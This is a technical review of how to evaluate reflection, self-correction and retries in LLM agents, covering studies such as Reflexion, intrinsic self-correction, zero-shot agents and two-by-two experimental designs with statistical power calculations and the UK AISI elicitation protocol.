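Shinn and colleagues used most of these in different experiments. For programming tasks, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its code against them, and reflected if any failed. This raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The results probably differed because the agent's tests were less reliable on MBPP. Solutions that passed them were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent more often stopped at a faulty solution.

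A further experiment tested the method's components separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. When it reflected and revised without running any tests, it solved 52%, apparently because it couldn't tell which solutions to leave alone. When it saw the test results but wrote no explanation of the failure, it again solved 60%. With both tests and explanations, it solved 68%. The differences from 60% are only four problems each, but they suggest that test results and written explanations help only when used together.

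A reliable signal doesn't guarantee a useful reflection, either. Shinn and colleagues stopped a test on 100 WebShop shopping requests after four attempts because the agent with reflections was doing no better than the one without. Its reflections contained no helpful ideas for new searches.

For HotpotQA, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent when it was wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, this feedback reveals the correct one. One printed example asks which of two singers, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has been in more bands. The agent answers Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On its second attempt, it credits each singer with seven bands but concludes that Craig has been in more, and passes.

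With this signal, a GPT-4 ReAct agent improved from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. Shinn and colleagues report that agents without reflection solved none of the questions they had failed, however often they retried. In a separate test without tools, reflection added 8 points over showing the agent only its last failed trajectory. These controls suggest that the written lesson helped, but they don't show how well the method would work for a user who has no answer key.

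Current models still depend on being told whether an attempt succeeded. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved physics puzzles in which it had to place a ball so that a chain of collisions reached a goal. With written lessons from earlier puzzles of the same type but no feedback on the new one, it solved 19%, or 45% if it reasoned at length. When it also learned whether each placement had succeeded, it solved 90%, and a full set of simulation tools raised this only to 91%. This feedback also lets an agent keep trying placements until one works, so the jump from 45% to 90% reflects both the information and the extra attempts. Here, at least, the feedback is legitimate, because anyone with the simulator could obtain it.

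### Self-correction without outside feedback

Without an outside signal, the model has to judge whether its own answer is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having a model answer questions without tools, criticise its answer, and answer again. One version used the correct answer to decide when to stop, while the other ran one or two rounds of review without access to the correct answer. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, which the model answered from memory.

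| Accuracy (%) | One answer | With gold labels | One review, no labels | Two reviews, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

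Only the versions with labels improved scores. The labels keep the model from reviewing answers that are already right, so it can't change them to wrong ones. Without labels, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant, asking the model to find problems with its answer pushed it towards another option and halved its score.

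Huang and colleagues also found two ways in which earlier studies had made self-correction look better than it was. One was to use an incomplete first prompt. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt included a question about missing words. GPT-3.5 used 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, it used 81.8% in one attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

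The other was that the methods being compared produced different numbers of answers. Debate between several copies of a model beat a single answer on mathematics problems, but a majority vote over the same number of responses did better still (88.2% against 83.0% with nine responses).

More recent models do better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that critique and revision raised the average score of several models from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain is doubtful because the starting score is below the 25% or so expected from blind guessing among the usual four options. This suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how its answers were read.

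In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several sets of questions, without tools or outside feedback. One set, SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. The table shows some of the results, all as percentages of the whole test.

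| Model and test | First answer | After review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 92.7 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
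| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, a model can check its own answer by inserting its values into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about three-quarters of its errors on this task and made no correct answer wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it broke slightly more answers than it fixed. Across BBEH problem types, the gain from review was larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and performed worse as a result.

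The general conclusion from 2023 therefore no longer holds, but unaided review still works mainly when the model has something to check its answer against. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from review, because Stav and colleagues compared the revised answers with a single first answer and did not test whether a vote among several answers would have done as well with the same amount of compute.

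It is also unclear whether stronger models are better at finding their own mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li that found weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors. In counts from Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro fixed a smaller share of its errors than DeepSeek V3.1 on the open-ended part of BBEH (9% versus 22%), but a larger share on the multiple-choice part (25% versus 11%). Training may matter more than general strength, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists several methods that teach a model to correct itself.

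### Seven attempts with an answer key

The most complete recent comparison for tool-using agents is by Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, who ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in thinking turned off. He compared a plain ReAct agent with four ways of spending more computation:

- One revision: after a single ReAct run, another call to the model reviews the trajectory and may rewrite the answer. It gets no gold label and can't use any tools.
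- Majority vote: the agent runs three times, and the most common answer wins.
- Merged answer: the agent runs three times, and another call to the model reads all three trajectories and settles on an answer.
- Reflexion: the agent makes up to seven attempts with gold-label stopping, and writes a plan after each failure.

Each method was run three times, with different random seeds, on 500 HotpotQA questions, 500 FEVER claims and 1,015 GSM8K problems. For GSM8K, the only tool was a calculator. The table gives average accuracy, followed by token use as a multiple of ReAct's.

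| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3% (1×) | 62.2% (1×) | 75.7% (1×) |
| One revision | 39.2% (1.35×) | 63.7% (1.71×) | 85.9% (1.28×) |
| Majority vote | 44.4% (3.04×) | 63.3% (3.07×) | 79.2% (3.07×) |
| Merged answer | 42.8% (3.86×) | 66.7% (4.29×) | 87.7% (3.75×) |
| Reflexion with gold labels | 46.0% (5.08×) | 78.4% (5.34×) | 84.7% (1.53×) |

Retries with gold labels gained 7.7 points on HotpotQA and 16.2 on FEVER, while a single revision without them gained 0.9 and 1.5. The revision's gains are smaller than the variation between seeds, so they may be noise. This fits the pattern from 2023, in which critique and retry helped only when gold labels were available.

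The comparison can't show that the labels caused the difference, though, because the Reflexion agent also had up to six more attempts, could search Wikipedia again, and wrote a plan for each new attempt. Any of these alone might have helped. Simhadri attributes many HotpotQA failures to repeated searches that never reached the needed facts, and a revision without tools can't fix those failures. To isolate the effect of the labels, an evaluator would have to run the same seven-attempt agent and let it judge its own answers. Simhadri leaves that test to future work and expects lower accuracy at a higher cost.

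On GSM8K, the unaided revision slightly outperformed Reflexion. Each question contains everything needed to solve it, so a second reading can catch an arithmetic slip without new evidence. The baseline may also have been unusually easy to improve. GPT-4 scored 95.5% on a sample of the same test in 2023 without tools, so the baseline's 75.7% with a much newer model suggests that the ReAct loop was losing correct answers. A revision step could recover some of these by reading the trajectory and stating the result properly.

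Gold labels raise the score in two ways. They prevent the agent from changing right answers to wrong ones, as in the 2023 experiments. They also let the agent know that its last answer was wrong, because the critique prompt describes the trajectory as unsuccessful. This matters most for FEVER, which has only three possible verdicts, so an agent that tried a different one each time would score 100% within three attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't switch verdicts this way. Among the most costly quarter of claims in one run, 97 ended in failure, and in 84 of those the agent had kept giving the same answer. Its written plans often failed to convey that the previous answer was wrong.

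The labels also affect token use, because the scaffold stops as soon as an answer is right. Easy questions therefore take one attempt, and most of the tokens go to hard ones. In one run on HotpotQA, the tenth of questions that used the most tokens took almost seven attempts each, and the agent solved 8% of them. Based on averages over all three runs, each additional correct answer took about 486,000 tokens on HotpotQA and 94,000 on FEVER, compared with about 9,200 and 3,500 for one ordinary ReAct run. A real agent would use more tokens, since it would sometimes keep retrying after a right answer.

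### When the agent judges its own attempts

*Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026) compared ReAct and Reflexion on ToolQA, a benchmark in which agents use 13 tools to query databases, search documents and run code. After each attempt, the Reflexion agent's own model read the trajectory and judged it a success or a failure. If it judged the attempt a failure, the agent wrote a short critique and tried again, up to three times. The correct answers were used only to score the final result. The table gives the average accuracy of four open reasoning models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3.

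| Subject of the questions | Easy, ReAct | Easy, Reflexion | Hard, ReAct | Hard, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (business listings) | 63% | 43% | 40% | 25% |
| Airbnb (lodgings) | 61% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Coffee (prices) | 55% | 52% | 8% | 9% |
| Flight (flight records) | 47% | 29% | 13% | 12% |
| SciREX (research papers) | 9% | 4% | 13% | 15% |

Reflexion scored lower than ReAct on eight of the ten sets and only 1 and 2 points higher on the other two. Its first attempt is an ordinary ReAct run, so retries should lower the score only if the model rejects right answers and replaces them with wrong ones. The pattern of losses fits this explanation. The largest losses, between 15 and 26 points, all occurred where ReAct was right at least 40% of the time and so had many right answers to lose. Where ReAct scored below 15%, the differences were small. The easy Coffee questions are an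 exception, since ReAct scored 55% on them and Reflexion scored only 3 points lower.

Another possible explanation is that the researchers may have put less effort into tuning Reflexion, since the comparison was part of a test of their own method. A count of how often the model misjudged its attempts would help decide between the explanations. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a Reflexion score obtained with gold labels as an estimate of what the agent would do alone. Simhadri found gains on every test when labels were available, while a similar loop that relied on self-judgement mostly did harm.

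### What a second chance is worth by itself

Even a retry with no critique at all will solve some tasks, because language models don't behave identically each time. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts would be

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Real agents fall far short of this. Yang and colleagues ran their GPT-4 Turbo coding agent six times on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, and it fixed an average of 17.94% of them per run.

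| Attempts | Solved at least once (observed) | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 62.8% |
| 6 | 32.7% | 69.5% |

Six real attempts solved as many tasks as the formula predicts for two. The main reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that the agent has its own chance *pᵢ* of solving task *i*, with an average of *p̄* over all tasks. Even if attempts at the same task are independent, the share solved in two attempts is

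pass@2 = 1 − (1 − *p̄*)² − Var(*pᵢ*)

The last term is the variance in the chance of success across tasks. It is zero only if all tasks are equally hard, so any spread in difficulty makes the result lower than the simple formula predicts. For this agent, the gap is 8.8 points, about 60% of the largest gap possible at its success rate. The gap would be largest if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest.

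By the same figures, an agent that had just solved a task would solve it again 67% of the time, while one that had just failed would succeed on a second run only 7% of the time. Yang and colleagues ran the agent at a temperature of 0, which makes the model output its most likely next word and so makes attempts more alike. A higher temperature might have produced more varied attempts and a larger gain from repeating them.

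A retry with a critique should be judged against the measured score for a blind retry. Suppose an evaluator gives this agent one retry with a written lesson, stops at the first success, and reports 24%. Compared with the original 18%, the lesson appears to have raised the score by a third. But a blind retry would also have reached 24%, so the lesson added nothing. Using the formula's prediction of 32.7% as the baseline would cause the opposite error, because an agent that reached 28% with a lesson would seem to do worse than a blind retry when it had actually beaten the measured score. Any score that keeps the better of two runs needs the same comparison with a measured blind retry.

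### Retries without reflection as the baseline

A reflection method should be compared with the measured results of retrying without reflection. Both agents should have the same success signal, stopping rule, maximum number of attempts and temperature, so that the only difference is whether a critique enters the new context. Shinn and colleagues made this comparison in ALFWorld, which makes that experiment more informative than many later ones.

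Simhadri did not include such a baseline, but his records of which questions each method solved allow a rough substitute. In one run on HotpotQA, plain ReAct answered 179 of 500 questions correctly.

| Method | Kept from ReAct's 179 | Gained from ReAct's 321 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three runs | 155 | 45 | 200 |
| Reflexion with gold labels | 174 | 47 | 221 |
| ReAct or the vote, whichever is right | 179 | 45 | 224 |

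Reflexion and the vote recovered almost the same number of missed questions. Reflexion led the vote by 21 questions, and 19 of those came from keeping answers that ReAct already had right, which gold-label stopping protects. The last row gives the vote the same protection by using the answer key to choose between its answer and ReAct's. Without any reflection, this combination solved slightly more questions than Reflexion, using about four-fifths of the tokens. This result conflicts with the finding by Shinn and colleagues that retries without reflection recover nothing.

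This result shows that a gain of nearly 8 points over a single attempt can occur without reflection. It doesn't prove that the critiques were useless, because it comes from one run of one model, and the vote's three runs used a higher temperature than the single ReAct run. The critiques may have contributed more on FEVER, where Reflexion gained much more.

When gold labels or another truthful signal trigger the retry, the retry reveals that the agent's last answer was wrong. That information alone can change what the agent does next, as the question about the two singers illustrates. An evaluator can separate this effect from that of the critique by adding another control, a third version of the agent that receives its previous answer and the verdict but no analysis. If this version does as well as the one with the critique, the critique added no benefit beyond the verdict.

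The versions should also have equal token budgets, because critiques and stored lessons make each attempt longer, and an agent without them could use the extra tokens for another attempt. If the intended user would have no outside signal of whether an answer is correct, the agent should decide when to stop in every version, and the correct answers should be withheld until the end.

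## Testing examples and reflection in one experiment

Solved examples and reflection can give an agent some of the same information. The solved apple game in the ALFWorld prompt shows the agent where to look before it starts, and a reflection written after a failed game may include the same information. If reflection could fully replace solved examples, an evaluator could leave out the examples, which may give away the plan, without lowering the score. Several studies have run agents that reflect without solved examples, but each leaves out at least one comparison needed to determine whether reflection can fully replace them.

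### A zero-shot agent for computer tasks

An early attempt came from Google Research. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 model on 43 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages with tasks such as logging in, forwarding an email or using a search box. The researchers ran each task in 25 random variants and gave the model the same instructions for every task, with no solved examples.

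The agent planned every action it could take on the current screen, carried them all out, and then planned for the next screen. When the environment signalled a problem, such as a failed task, a loop or an action that changed nothing, the agent reflected and tried again:

1. The model reads the trajectory, names the earliest wrong action and suggests a replacement.
2. The scaffold restarts the task and repeats every action before the mistake.
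3. At the mistaken step, the scaffold forces the replacement, so the model cannot ignore its own advice.
4. The scaffold keeps a list of failed clicks for each step and removes those elements' identifiers from the screen description, which stops the model from clicking them again.
5. If the model later corrects an earlier step, the scaffold deletes the corrections for all the steps after it.

Li and colleagues added these rules because a model given only written reminders sometimes repeated the same mistake or alternated between two wrong actions. They compared the agent with RCI and AdaPlanner, two agents from 2023 that received demonstrations and could also revise their plans. The table gives average completion rates on the tasks that all three attempted.

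| Tasks | Zero-shot, one attempt | Zero-shot, with reflection | RCI, few-shot | AdaPlanner, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, several steps (16 tasks) | 95.3% | 97.3% (3 attempts) | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Several screens (11 tasks) | 73.5% | 87.3% (5 attempts) | 85.8% | 89.7% |

With reflection, the zero-shot agent matched the few-shot agents on the harder tasks. An easier task illustrates how reflection helped. The agent must click a certain type of widget, such as "text", but clicking an input field or a text area counts as wrong. The zero-shot agent had no demonstration to show it this convention. It succeeded in 64% of variants on its first attempt and 96% within three attempts, because it learned from failing that it had misread the word.

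The comparison has several weaknesses. RCI ran on a different model, GPT-3.5. The few-shot agents also saw page code that sometimes included content a user would have to click to reveal, which made some tasks easier for them. More importantly, the zero-shot agent retried only when the environment reported a problem, so retrying, like gold-label stopping, could not lower its score. Over all 13 multi-screen tasks, successes rose from 235 of 325 runs to 283 within five attempts, and three tasks accounted for 31 of the 48 extra successes.

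Li and colleagues did not test retries without a critique. They used a temperature of 0, so a plain retry would mostly repeat the failed actions. A better control would disable the failed clicks but leave out the critique, since an agent that can't click the same wrong tab twice may find the right one by elimination.

Their ablation removed either the rules for managing corrections or the step that disables failed clicks. On five hard tasks with three attempts each, completion rates fell in both cases. The agent still wrote critiques in both reduced versions, so the experiment shows that a scaffold should enforce the model's corrections, but not how much the critiques themselves helped.

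### Reflection within a single attempt

A more recent agent, described in *ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2025), reflects without demonstrations, a second attempt, or access to the correct answer. A model rates the progress of each step from 0 to 10. Every three steps, another model call revises the agent's instructions based on the last few results. If five ratings in a row are below 4, a model writes a longer diagnosis of the likely cause and a new plan, which the agent follows for five steps without further revisions.

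They ran each version ten times on 134 ALFWorld games, with at most 15 steps per game. The table gives the average percentage of games solved.

| Version, all without demonstrations | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 46.3 | 35.1 |
| Diagnosis when stuck | 53.0 | 42.5 |
| Revision every three steps | 69.4 | 61.2 |
| Both | 88.1 | 75.4 |

Reflection nearly doubled GPT-5's score and more than doubled the small Qwen model's. Diagnosis alone, the part closest to Reflexion, added only about 7 points. The full method used many more model calls than the agent without reflection, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

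It is less clear how much a demonstration would have added. Kadu and Krishnan report that GPT-5 scored 5.2 points below ReflAct, which had one demonstration. That gap is consistent with a comparison to the 93.3% that Kim and colleagues measured for ReflAct with GPT-4o, an older model. With a demonstration, GPT-5 might have scored higher than GPT-4o. If so, reflection made up for less of the missing demonstration than the 5.2-point gap suggests.

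Most of the shortfall was in games about heating objects or examining them under a lamp. According to Kadu and Krishnan, an ALFWorld demonstration shows which commands work in which places, where to search, and which appliance does which job. An agent can learn the first two by trying things and noticing what makes progress, but it isn't told that heating requires the microwave. Reflection can thus replace demonstrations for information the agent can easily discover by acting, but it is a poor substitute for them when the environment doesn't reveal the facts the agent needs.

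On Qwen-3-8B, the full ReflexGrad method also beat three other revision and search methods by at least 2.7 points, although each of them had one demonstration and used a similar amount of computation. This shows that a good zero-shot scaffold can beat a weaker one with an example, but the study did not test ReflexGrad with an example, so it does not show whether reflection made the example redundant.

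### Four agents on four sets of tasks

In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested demonstrations and reflection side by side. The paper is about a system that edits the scaffold for each task, but the relevant results come from the simpler comparison agents, which all ran the small open model Qwen3.5-9B.

- Default: a zero-shot tool-calling loop.
- ReAct: the same loop, plus demonstrations and an instruction to write a thought with each action.
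- Self-Refine: before each action, the model proposes it, criticises the proposal and revises it.
- Reflection: if the first episode does not fully succeed, the model writes a critique and plays a second episode.

The tasks came from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and DBBench (a set of questions about databases). Scores are percentages of tasks solved, except for ScienceWorld, which gives partial credit out of 100.

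| Tasks | Default | ReAct | Self-Refine | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (150 tasks) | 40.7 | 60.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| ScienceWorld (149) | 25.7 | 26.7 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DBBench (120) | 57.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 60.8 |
| WebShop (200) | 34.5 | 33.5 | 18.5 | 41.0 |
| Average | 39.6 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 47.5 |

Reflection appears to raise average scores more than demonstrations do, but the Reflection score counts the better of two attempts, while the default agent gets only one. A second attempt can raise this score but not lower it, even if the critique is useless. The effect may be largest on ScienceWorld, where even slightly more partial credit on the second attempt raises the score.

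If the Reflection agent's first attempts did exactly as well as the default agent's, its second attempts solved 14 of the 89 failed ALFWorld games (16%), 4 of the 51 failed DBBench questions (8%) and 13 of the 131 failed WebShop requests (10%). By comparison, the GPT-4 Turbo coding agent that Yang and colleagues ran six times solved about 7% of its failures simply by running again. The tasks and models are different, but retrying without reflection could plausibly explain much of the gain on DBBench and WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is harder to explain this way.

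Demonstrations made a clear difference only on ALFWorld, where ReAct solved 30 more games than the default agent. They can't have helped much by teaching the model the commands, because the scaffold listed the available actions at every step. They may have shown the model how to search and plan, or the gain may have come from the instruction to write thoughts. Zhang and colleagues changed the demonstrations and the instruction at the same time, so their results can't separate the two effects.

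Reflection recovered less than half of ReAct's gain on ALFWorld, even with the extra attempt. On the other three sets, ReAct did about as well as the default agent, so reflection had little gain to recover. Critique before each action never raised the score and cut the number of successful shopping trips from 69 to 37. Each score comes from a single run, and most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

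### The two-by-two design

To test whether reflection can replace demonstrations, an evaluator needs four versions of one agent: one with neither, one with demonstrations only, one with reflection only, and one with both. Their scores are Y₀₀, Y₁₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁, where the first digit shows whether the prompt has demonstrations and the second whether the agent reflects.

The main effect of each choice is its average effect over both settings of the other choice:

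Demonstrations = ½ [(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)]

Reflection = ½ [(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)]

The interaction measures how much the effect of demonstrations changes when the agent reflects:

Interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)

The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented scores (%) | No reflection | Reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40 | 48 | +8 |
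| Demonstrations | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| Effect of demonstrations | +12 | +6 | |

The main effect of demonstrations is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 points, and that of reflection is (8 + 2)/2 = 5 points. The interaction is 6 − 12 = −6 points. If the two effects added up, the agent with both would score 60%, but it scores 54%. Reflection halves the gain from demonstrations, from 12 points to 6. An evaluator who ran only the first row would see that reflection adds 8 points for a zero-shot agent, but not that it adds only 2 for an agent with demonstrations.

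Real interactions can be much larger. *ClawsBench* (2026), which evaluates office agents in simulated workspaces, tested two additions to the scaffold, a set of skills and a meta prompt, separately and together. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the skills alone raised the success rate by 47 points and the meta prompt alone by 54. The interaction was −51 points, so adding both raised it by about 50, no more than the meta prompt alone. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the separate gains were 22 and 26 points, and the interaction of −9 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

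The paper suggests that task difficulty capped the stronger model's performance. A negative interaction can mean that two additions help in the same way, or that any useful addition is enough for the model to solve every task it can. Comparing which tasks the agent solves with each addition helps to distinguish the possible explanations. If demonstrations and reflection each let the agent solve mostly the same extra tasks, they may be interchangeable, or those may be the only extra tasks the model can solve. If the extra tasks differ but the agent with both additions solves only some of each group, the two are probably interfering with each other.

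An interaction can also be positive. In the ReflexGrad results, diagnosis and frequent revision together gained 12 points more for GPT-5 than the sum of their separate gains. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports a smaller positive interaction from a test of all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, which did not include demonstrations. Over ten runs of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, reflection after each step lowered the score of an agent with tools from 0.233 to 0.193. When the prompt also told the model how to lay out its reasoning, reflection changed the score from 0.215 to 0.220. The interaction is therefore +0.045, but it may be noise, since a formula without interactions predicted the 32 scores better than one with them.

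In Liu's experiments, the effect of reflection also depended on the model and task. Reflection helped the same small model on school mathematics and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, each in a single run. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination tested. A two-by-two result for one model and one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

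### Keeping the four versions comparable

All four versions should have the same success signal, stopping rule, number of attempts and temperature, as in the comparison of retries with and without critiques. They also need the same tasks, model version and tool descriptions.

The model may imitate demonstrations that contain no reflection and skip its own, but demonstrations with reflection show it how to reflect as well as how to solve the task. The ReflAct experiments had this weakness, because their ALFWorld demonstration contained more thoughts than the one for ReAct. The scaffold can avoid the problem by sending a message before submission that asks the model to check its work. It can send this message whatever the demonstrations show, so both versions with demonstrations can have identical prompts. The versions without reflection would get a neutral message at the same point.

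Equal token budgets matter because demonstrations and reflection use tokens differently. The scaffold resends a demonstration at every step, while reflection mostly adds new text and extra turns. An evaluator can set one limit on total tokens per task, including the resent prompt, and let the simpler versions use the tokens they save for more steps. These versions may still stop early, so the evaluator should report the tokens used as well as the limit. A limit in dollars could favour a different version, because providers usually charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads.

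### How many tasks the experiment needs

Evaluators often plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the true difference if it is as large as expected. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the calculation adds two values from the normal distribution, 1.960 for the threshold and 0.842 for the power, to get 2.802.

If two agents attempt different tasks, and both solve about half of theirs, the number of tasks needed per agent to detect a difference δ is

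n = 2.802² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,570 tasks per agent, or 3,140 in total, and few agent benchmarks are that large.

Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number considerably. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which agent is better, so only the share *d* of tasks that change outcome matters:

n = 2.802² × *d* / δ²

If 13% of tasks change outcome, as in one comparison of scaffolds on current models, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 400 tasks. About 53 of those would change outcome, roughly 37 in one direction and 16 in the other.

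This formula follows from the one in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos. In that audit, a gain of 3.0 points from one method was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 from another on the same number of questions, because fewer answers had changed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of results from a language-model leaderboard and found that using the same items for both results reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The reduction from 1,570 to 400 tasks, a factor of about 3.9, is towards the upper end of that range. At the median factor, the experiment would need about 730 tasks.

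Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect of the same size. Each of the four scores has a weight of one half in a main effect and one in the interaction. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, and matching the main effect's precision takes four times as much data. The table applies this to a 5-point difference with *d* = 0.13, assuming that the effect of demonstrations with reflection and the effect without it vary independently from task to task.

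| Comparison | Tasks | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions, different tasks | 3,140 | 3,140 |
| Two versions, same tasks | 408 | 816 |
| Main effect, four versions, same tasks | 204 | 816 |
| Interaction, four versions, same tasks | 816 | 3,264 |

If the evaluator only wants a main effect, testing all four versions takes no more runs than testing two, since half as many tasks give the same precision. But an interaction is often smaller than the main effects, and detecting one that is half the size of a main effect requires sixteen times as much data. With all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the smallest interaction the experiment could reliably detect is about 6.4 points, slightly larger than the one in the invented example. With ALFWorld's 134 games, the smallest is about 12 points.

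Repeated runs can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. According to figures from Yang and colleagues, two identical runs of their coding agent gave different outcomes on about 12% of tasks. If most changed outcomes are random in this way, running each version several times and averaging the results for each task removes much of the noise. However, repeated runs can't show whether the result would hold for other tasks. Kadu and Krishnan's ten runs make their averages precise for those 134 games but don't add games to the sample. Likewise, the 325 results in Li and colleagues' significance tests came from only 13 tasks.

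### The UK AISI protocol

Even with enough statistical power, results can be biased if an evaluator tunes one version more carefully than the others or tests on the tasks used for tuning. In July 2025, UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments that addresses these problems, along with a longer checklist. The table applies the protocol's main points to the two-by-two design.

| Part of the protocol | In this experiment |
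|---|---|
| Establish a baseline | The zero-shot agent without reflection, tuned as carefully as the other versions |
| Choose a specific type of analysis | Decide before the test whether the main question concerns an effect or the interaction |
| Run a pilot study | Estimate token use and how many tasks change outcome |
| Avoid data leakage | Keep test tasks out of demonstrations and prompt tuning |
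| Allow for differences between tuning and test data | Check whether demonstrations match the test tasks better than a user's examples would |
| Find and fix egregious failures | Make sure that the parser accepts the model's output in all four versions |
| Report positive and negative results | Publish all four scores, including those that show no benefit |

The protocol also covers prompt design, scaffold construction and proper tool use, and includes an instruction to try every prompting technique that might help. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms. Fixing serious failures first is especially important in a two-by-two test. If the parser rejects a zero-shot agent's answers but a demonstration shows the right format, the demonstration will appear to teach the agent how to solve the task. Reflection might then appear to be a substitute for the demonstration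 because it corrects the same formatting error.

A pilot needs to be fairly large to be useful for planning. If 7 of 50 pilot tasks change outcome, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. Detecting a 5-point difference between two versions would then take about 220 to 820 tasks, so a cautious evaluator would plan for the higher number or run a larger pilot.

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which draws on UK AISI's protocol, suggests avoiding leakage by using three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test, which the evaluator should not look at during tuning. A benchmark of 500 tasks would then have 100 to 150 for the test. Under the same assumptions as before, even 150 tasks could reliably show an interaction only if it were about 12 points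 or more. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator tuning only a few prompts could reasonably use 50 tasks for that and keep the rest for the test.

Tasks kept separate from the test can still be closely related to it. Li and colleagues designed their prompts and ran their test on different random variants of the same 43 tasks. In one of the coding tests in *Turbo Harness*, the training and test problems came from the same 25 software projects. Both tests can show that a method works on new cases of a familiar kind. In a two-by-two experiment, demonstrations from the same projects as the test would probably look more useful than demonstrations from elsewhere. Reflection would then seem a worse substitute for demonstrations than it is for a user who has no examples from the same projects.

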